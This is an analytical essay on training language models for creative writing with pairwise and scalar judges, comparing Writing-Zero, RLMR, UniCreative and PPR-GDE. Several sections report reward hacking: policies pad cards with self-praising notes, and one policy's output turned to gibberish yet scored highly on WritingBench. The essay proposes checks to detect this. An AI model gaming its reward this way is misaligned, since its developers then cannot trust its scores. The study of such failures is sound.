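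Human annotators also compared outputs on 200 prompts. They preferred RLMR in 45.5% of comparisons against the policy trained on the writing score alone and in 33.5% against the simple average. The rest were ties or losses. The paper's abstract claims a win rate of 72.75%, which happens to equal 45.5% plus half of the remaining 54.5%. That calculation would be fair only if all the remaining comparisons were ties.

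RLMR uses a scalar reward model and GRPO, the combination that produced the long responses in Jia and colleagues' table. Its results therefore suggest that a pairwise judge isn't necessary to control length. But the checklist can only enforce the requirements it contains. The cat's owner set no word limit and didn't forbid design notes, so a card with four alternatives and a commentary might pass. A developer could add an unstated requirement to every checklist, such as that the response contain only the text the user asked for.

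### How to detect length hacking

The easiest check is to plot response length throughout training, separately for each kind of prompt. If farewell cards triple in length while stories hardly change, an overall average can fail to show it. Each curve should start with the model's length before training, which is missing from Writing-Zero's table. A rising curve shows which outputs someone should read for padding, though it isn't proof of padding, since a base model may write too little at first.

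The share of a response that is explanation is a more specific measure. A developer can have a language model mark all the text a user would have to delete before using the response, then check a sample of the markings by hand. If the marked share rises from 5% to 20% while the main text stays the same length, the policy has probably learned to add notes.

The same markings allow a test of the judge before training starts. The test removes the notes from a few hundred responses and has the judge compare each shortened version with the original, in both orders. Both versions contain the same card, so a judge that prefers the originals is rewarding the notes. The test can also include harder pairs. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) pairs short correct answers with long wrong ones, and long correct answers with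 short wrong ones. For writing, the equivalent would be to pair a good card without notes with a weaker one that has them, and a good long card with a weak short one. Readers would decide which cards are good.

Win rates between responses of similar length show whether the policy has improved in ways other than length. Suppose the trained policy beats its starting version in 64% of all comparisons, but in only 52% of comparisons where the responses differ in length by less than 10%. Most of the apparent progress would then come from longer responses. However, the matched pairs may come from unusual prompts, and there may be few of them once the policy has become much wordier.

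A regression like the one in length-controlled AlpacaEval uses all the comparisons instead. In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) propose a statistical model that jointly corrects for verbosity, position, a judge's severity and its preference for its own outputs. They point out that collecting more verdicts can't remove these biases, and that fitting the model takes very little compute compared with running the judge. This kind of correction can go too far when a text is longer for a good reason, such as an extra memory of the cat, so the developer still needs some readers to compare the texts.

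## Do the trained models write better and stay varied?

Writing-Zero's responses were shorter and less padded than the scalar-trained policy's, but that doesn't make them better. Jia and colleagues measured quality on two benchmarks. WritingBench draws its prompts from six fields, only one of which is literature and art. The second benchmark is an in-house set of 211 prompts, and their separate scalar reward model, Eval RM, scores the responses.

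The experiment started from two models. The base model became Writing-Zero. The other was an in-house model that reasons before it answers and had already been trained on example responses. Training it further with the pairwise judge and BRPO produced Writing-R1.

| Starting model | Training | WritingBench | In-house set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | None | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Base model | Scalar model and GRPO | 8.87 | 2.83 |
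| Base model | Pairwise judge and BRPO (Writing-Zero) | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Supervised model | None | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| Supervised model | Scalar model and GRPO | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Supervised model | Pairwise judge and BRPO (Writing-R1) | 8.68 | 3.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1, for comparison | – | 8.55 | 3.20 |

Training with the pairwise judge raised both the WritingBench and Eval RM scores from both starting points, and the gain over the base model was large. But from both starting points, the scalar-trained policy scored higher than the pairwise-trained policy on WritingBench and lower on Eval RM, so which training method is better depends on the score used.

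### High marks for unreadable text

The highest WritingBench score in the table, 8.87, went to a policy whose text had become largely unreadable. Jia and colleagues cross out the score because reward hacking may have inflated it, and they conclude that the benchmark is vulnerable to such hacking.

WritingBench uses one language model to write criteria for each prompt and a second, specially trained one to grade the response. If a policy can gain two points over the base model while its text turns to gibberish, a lead of a few tenths between readable models is weak evidence that the higher-scoring one writes better. *Writing-RL*, *R²-Write* and *RLMR* all report gains on WritingBench, so the same doubt applies to those gains unless readers or other tests confirm them.

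Jia and colleagues say that Eval RM resists the problem, and it scored the unreadable policy a full point below Writing-Zero. Yet that policy's 2.83 is far above the base model's 1.23 and only 0.37 below DeepSeek-R1's 3.20. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry scale, the policy would still win about 41% of its comparisons with DeepSeek-R1. Its average may combine some good responses with some terrible ones. But Eval RM may also overrate gibberish, because it is itself a reward model, trained on people's choices between earlier responses, few of which were probably gibberish.

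Leading commercial models can make similar mistakes. *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (AFP, in The Star, 2026) describes experiments by Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. He took a plain text about a man who notices a surveillance camera in the rain, made it more and more far-fetched, and asked OpenAI's models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, to rate its literary quality out of 10. They consistently gave higher ratings to near-nonsense with phrases such as "Photons whispering prayers", even with reasoning switched on.

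Heilig's work has not yet been peer reviewed. The models also rated the texts on a scale, so the result doesn't show that a pairwise judge would choose nonsense over a plain sentence. Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who was not involved, doubts that people are very different from the models. Heilig noticed that GPT had begun to call some of his earlier test phrases a "literary experiment", and he suspects that OpenAI had taught it to recognise them. Such a fix wouldn't help in reinforcement learning, where the policy keeps producing new phrases.

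Readable stories are also hard to evaluate automatically. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) used 100 stories by people and 100 by five language models. Human readers and a language model judge rated each story, with its source hidden, on creativity and ten related qualities.

| Quality, out of 5 | Readers, human stories | Readers, AI stories | Model, human stories | Model, AI stories |
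|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

The readers' ratings differed significantly on only two of the 11 qualities, elaboration and authenticity, and were higher for the AI stories on both. The model rated the AI stories higher on all 11. On six of them, including creativity and originality, it gave every AI story full marks.

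Identical scores like these would give GRPO no learning signal. A pairwise judge would still pick a winner, though perhaps not by criteria that readers share. On the human stories, the model's ratings for surprise were unrelated to the readers' (a rank correlation of 0.01), and its ratings for creativity were only weakly related (0.23). The model's creativity ratings were most closely tied to elaboration, while the readers' were more closely tied to qualities such as novelty, originality and surprise. A policy trained on this model's preferences would probably add detail, whether or not the detail was interesting.

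### What readers preferred

Jia and colleagues report one test with human judges, which involved Writing-R1 and not Writing-Zero. It covered 166 prompts.

| Writing-R1 compared with | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model it started from | 47 | 106 | 13 |
| Scalar-trained policy from the same start | 28 | 120 | 18 |

A sign test can show whether chance might explain these results. It leaves out the ties and asks how often a fair coin would produce a result at least as lopsided. Against the supervised model, Writing-R1 won 47 of 60 decided comparisons:

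P(47 or more heads in 60 tosses) ≈ 0.000006

Doubling this to count equally lopsided results in the other direction gives a probability of about 0.000012, or one in 80,000. Chance is not a plausible explanation, so the training helped.

Against the scalar-trained policy, Writing-R1 won 28 of 46:

P(28 or more heads in 46 tosses) ≈ 0.092

Doubling this gives 0.18, so a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, nearly one time in five. Writing-R1 would have needed 31 wins out of 46 to pass the usual 5% threshold. If it really does win 61% of decided comparisons, a test would need about 160 of them to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At this rate of ties, that means roughly 600 prompts.

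Readers therefore confirmed that training with the pairwise judge improved the supervised model, but not that it worked better than training with the scalar model. They saw no clear difference in 72% of the comparisons between the two trained policies.

The human judges' verdicts lend Eval RM some support. On the Bradley–Terry scale, its scores predict that Writing-R1 should win 65% of comparisons with the supervised model and 56% with the scalar-trained policy. With each tie counted as half a win, it won 60% and 53% in the human judgments. The scalar-trained policy had ranked first on WritingBench. But Jia and colleagues report no human comparison for Writing-Zero, so the evidence for its large gain is mainly automatic scores.

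They also don't report whether the human judges knew which policy wrote each text. Other studies suggest this matters. The University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026) describes research in which people found AI-assisted writing less authentic and enjoyable even when the content was identical. According to *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025), language model judges have a stronger form of the same bias. The same feature could count for or against a text, depending on its supposed author.

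Readers may still like what the models write despite the bias. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026) reports on a study in which 1,682 people each read six short stories. They rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement than the human ones. The AI stories gained a further 3% when readers believed a person had written them. Studies like this show that AI stories can please readers, but they don't show how much any particular kind of training contributes.

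### Why did the less accurate judge do better?

The scalar model agreed with human preferences more often than the pairwise judge did, by 7 to 8 points on writing. Yet Eval RM gave higher scores to the policies trained with the pairwise judge.

When training started from the supervised model, the lead over the scalar-trained policy was 0.24 points on Eval RM, and the readers' verdicts are compatible with no difference. When it started from the base model, the lead was 1.01 points, but the scalar-trained policy had broken down. The main thing to explain is therefore why it broke down.

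The pairwise judge's mistakes may be harder to exploit. Accuracy measures how often a judge is wrong, but not whether its mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose that in 5% of the test pairs one card has a self-praising note, and that a judge always prefers that card. If that card is worse half the time, this habit lowers the judge's accuracy by only 2.5 points. But in training, the policy can learn to add such a note to every card. A judge that was wrong at random in 42% of pairs would slow the policy's learning but give it no pattern to exploit.

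The scalar-trained policy's long explanations fit this account. But pairwise judges also have exploitable biases, as Tripathi and colleagues' rewritten responses and the decline of Raychev and colleagues' story-writer showed. Writing-Zero's judge may have had fewer such biases, or the run may have ended before the policy learned to exploit them.

The difference might instead come from the algorithm, because BRPO caps the advantage of a lone high-scoring response. A base model often writes strange text, and if the scalar model occasionally overrated some of it, GRPO would have reinforced that text much more strongly than BRPO. The supervised model should write strange text less often, which would explain why the published examples from its scalar run are readable.

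Other work suggests that comparison may help even without this cap. In *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer in the voice of a given character, using GRPO with either separate scores or pairwise verdicts. In the 3-billion-parameter model, pairwise verdicts raised the score for matching the character's style from 4.88 to 4.97 out of 5, and the score for giving a reasonable answer from 2.51 to 2.81. The pairwise run is close to the one missing from the Writing-Zero experiments, which would combine a pairwise judge with GRPO. But it also discarded contradictory verdicts and gave shorter winners a larger reward, and a language model did the grading.

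The test pairs may also differ too much from the texts the judges read during training. Familiarity with Alibaba's own data can't fully explain the scalar model's higher accuracy, because the scalar model also led on RewardBench and on that benchmark's Chinese version (89.4% against 86.1%). None of these sets was designed to test whether a judge can detect that a policy is starting to produce gibberish. A judge might detect gibberish more easily beside a readable text than alone, and the usual accuracy figures wouldn't show this. To measure how accurate each judge was during training, people would have to compare responses from the same training groups at several stages of the run.

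None of this is a reason to prefer an inaccurate judge. In *Rewarding Creativity*, the more accurate judge trained the better writer.

### When penalties do part of the work

*UniCreative*, the Baidu system from April 2026, combines pairwise verdicts with fixed rules. Its policy should outline long texts before writing them and write short ones, such as greetings, directly. For each prompt it writes six responses, and the judge compares each with its own randomly drawn peer, whereas BRPO uses one anchor for the whole group. The reward has three parts:

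reward = verdict (+2 or −2) − 5 for planning wrongly − up to 5 for a bad length

"Planning wrongly" means outlining a short text or failing to outline a long one. These rules can outweigh the judge's verdict. A farewell card that wins its comparison but begins with an outline gets 2 − 5 = −3, which is lower than the −2 for a losing card without an outline. GRPO then normalises these totals within the group.

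The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3 and tested them on WritingBench, scored here out of 100, and on a set of Chinese greetings.

| Model size | WritingBench | Literature and art only | Greetings rated excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 63.06 → 73.65 | 58.13 → 68.54 | 64.2% → 90.0% |
| 4 billion | 71.35 → 77.36 | 64.38 → 72.61 | 74.0% → 91.4% |
| 8 billion | 77.11 → 82.42 | 73.68 → 80.80 | 68.0% → 93.6% |

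On greetings, the largest of these models slightly beat Claude Sonnet 4.5's 93.2%. But the paper attributes the improvement to skipping the outline, which the policy learned to do from a fixed penalty. The judge was also trained on preferences from the same collection of greetings. No run used the pairwise judge's verdicts without the penalties, so the results don't show how much the judge contributed. The paper also reports no comparison by human readers.

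*UniCreative* presents the rising average reward as the best evidence that its algorithm works. But with peer anchors, the verdicts should average zero however much the policy improves, so the total reward can rise only if the penalties shrink. The rise therefore shows that the policy is learning the rules for outlines and length, but not that it is learning to write better.

The average shouldn't rise above zero either, but it reached about +0.3 in the two larger models. Even with no penalties left, responses would have to win 57.5% of the comparisons with their own peers to produce that average. A judge that favoured the position in which the response appeared would raise the average in this way.

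It is also unclear how these methods perform in finished products. Jia and colleagues chose their in-house prompts to resemble real use, but neither they nor the Baidu team reported how users responded to a released model.

### Why rewarding wins narrows the style

A policy can write better cards and still write nearly the same card for everybody. The reward encourages this because it depends on whether a response beats another response, regardless of how many similar ones the policy has already written.

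Suppose half of a policy's farewell cards are solemn and half are funny, all equally well written, and 55% of readers prefer a solemn one. Let q be the chance that the judge picks a solemn card over a funny one. Under the ideal update that Wu and colleagues use in SPPO, with a step size of 1, each round changes the odds of a solemn card as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(q − 1/2)

The current mix doesn't appear in the exponent, so solemn cards keep their advantage even when funny ones have become rare.

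| Rounds | Solemn cards if q = 0.55 | Solemn cards if q = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 62% | 99% |
| 50 | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 99% | over 99.9% |

In the middle column, the judge reproduces the readers' split exactly, and the policy still ends up writing almost only solemn cards. In the last column, the judge always picks the majority's choice, and the policy reaches the same result ten times faster. Either way, the 45% of readers who wanted a funny card hardly ever get one. A scalar reward model that scored solemn cards slightly higher would push the policy in the same direction.

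The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model could stop this, but only if it is strong enough. In the standard theoretical solution, the odds between two styles can change by at most a factor of e^(reward gap / penalty coefficient). *UniCreative* and Cao and colleagues both set the coefficient to 0.001. With a reward gap of 0.1, the factor would be e^100, so in theory a penalty this weak does almost nothing to preserve the less popular style.

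Narrowing also makes judging harder, because the texts become more similar. This may be one reason contradictory verdicts became more common during the Open Rubric System run.

In *UniCreative*'s training curves, entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the policy's next token is, falls steadily at all three model sizes and ends lowest for the two larger models. The team had turned off the bonus that some developers use to keep entropy up, and they interpret the fall as a sign of a maturing policy. But entropy is an indirect measure of variety in ideas. A policy could describe the cat asleep in the sun in twenty different wordings and never produce another memory. Jia and colleagues report no measure of variety for Writing-Zero.

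### Rewarding variety within the group

Cao and colleagues, from an AI company of China Telecom, compared the meanings of several responses to the same prompt and added a reward for differences between them. Their method, which they published in May 2026 and call PPR-GDE, works as follows:

1. The policy writes eight responses to a prompt.
2. The algorithm splits them at random into four pairs, so each response has exactly one opponent.
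3. The judge compares each pair in both orders.
4. If it picks the same response both times, that response gets a positive reward and its opponent a negative one. If the verdicts contradict each other, both responses drop out of the update.
5. Among the winners, the shortest gets the full reward and longer ones get proportionally less.
6. Responses that differ more in meaning from the others get an additional reward.
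7. GRPO normalises the totals over the responses that remain.

This takes eight calls to the judge, whereas comparing the other seven responses with a single anchor in both orders would take 14. Pairing needs fewer calls because each comparison gives a reward for two responses. However, the rewards depend on how the responses are paired, since the second-best response may be paired with the best and receive the full penalty.

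The length rule multiplies a winner's reward by this ratio:

length factor = length of the shortest winner / length of this winner

For the variety reward, another model converts each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The algorithm divides the responses into subgroups and measures how far each one lies from its subgroup's average. It rescales these distances so that the most typical response gets 0 and the most unusual one gets 1. If the distances are all nearly the same, everyone gets 0. The total is then:

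reward = pairwise reward + λ × variety reward

Take four farewell cards in two pairs, with a full pairwise reward of 1 and λ also set to 1.

| Card | Words | Verdict | Pairwise reward | Variety reward | Advantage without variety | Advantage with variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | Beats B | +1 | 0 | +1.26 | +0.70 |
| B | 80 | Loses to A | −1 | 0.5 | −0.98 | −0.98 |
| C | 120 | Beats D | +0.5 | 1 | +0.70 | +1.26 |
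| D | 90 | Loses to C | −1 | 0.5 | −0.98 | −0.98 |

Card C is twice as long as A and gets half the pairwise reward, but it finishes ahead because its content is unusual. With these settings, a loser can't overtake a winner by being unusual, because a loser's total is at most −1 + 1 = 0 and a winner's is always above 0.

The length rule compares winners only with one another, so responses can still grow longer together. If every winner in a group has 300 words, they all get the full reward. The published examples suggest that this may have happened. When asked, as the poet Li Bai, what gives people warmth and comfort, the policy trained with ordinary GRPO answers in one line about home, friends and the scent of books. The PPR-GDE policy writes a scene with stage directions, in which Li Bai repeatedly tells his friend that the friend is spring. In another example, the PPR-GDE policy plays an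 emperor who lists five vices and declares three of them the most important without saying which. Cao and colleagues present these answers as more expressive, but some readers would call them wordy.

To measure variety, the researchers grouped the responses by meaning and counted the clusters.

| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | PPR-GDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 3.28 | 1.54 | 1.98 | 2.27 |
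| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 4.08 | 1.97 | 2.39 | 3.02 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 3.53 | 1.60 | 1.39 | 2.04 |

Every kind of training reduced variety. Models trained with PPR-GDE kept 15% to 47% more clusters than those trained with GRPO, about 30% more on average, but still lost between a quarter and two fifths of the clusters they had before training. On variety of wording, measured by a count of distinct two-word phrases, PPR-GDE scored below GRPO in both Qwen2.5 models and above it only in the smallest model.

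Tests with parts of the method removed show where the variety comes from. These are for the largest model.

| Reward | Character's style | Reasonable answers | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 4.88 | 2.51 | 1.98 |
| Pairwise verdicts | 4.97 | 2.81 | 1.84 |
| Pairwise verdicts and variety | 4.99 | 2.60 | 2.27 |
| Separate scores and variety | 4.22 | 2.72 | 7.67 |

Pairwise verdicts alone left slightly fewer clusters than separate scores did, so the gain in variety here came from the explicit reward for it, not from comparison. Adding that reward lowered the score for reasonable answers from 2.81 to 2.60. The untrained model had scored 3.11, higher than any of the trained versions.

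In the last row, the reward for variety dominated training. The policy produced more than twice as many clusters as the untrained model, but it matched its characters much less well than the other trained versions did. Cao and colleagues conclude that the pairwise reward limits the influence of the variety reward. The coarse scale for separate scores may also have contributed. The judge could give only whole numbers from 0 to 5, and once most responses in a group get the same number, the variety reward determines nearly everything that GRPO reinforces.

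Raising λ from 0 to 1 steadily increased the number of clusters and hardly changed the style score. But that score was close to its maximum of 5, which left little room to measure differences in quality. Language models did all the grading, and the researchers leave human evaluation to future work. They also tested only small models on role-play, with responses of at most 512 tokens, so the effect on stories or poems is unknown.

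Distance in meaning is also an imperfect target, because a card that makes no sense may lie far from the others. Tutone and colleagues found that stories whose sentences differed more in meaning tended to get slightly lower creativity ratings from readers. They measured variety within a single story, not between stories, but their result is a reason not to treat distance between embeddings as creativity. A more direct test would be to show readers several cards from each policy for the same cat and ask which set they would rather choose from.
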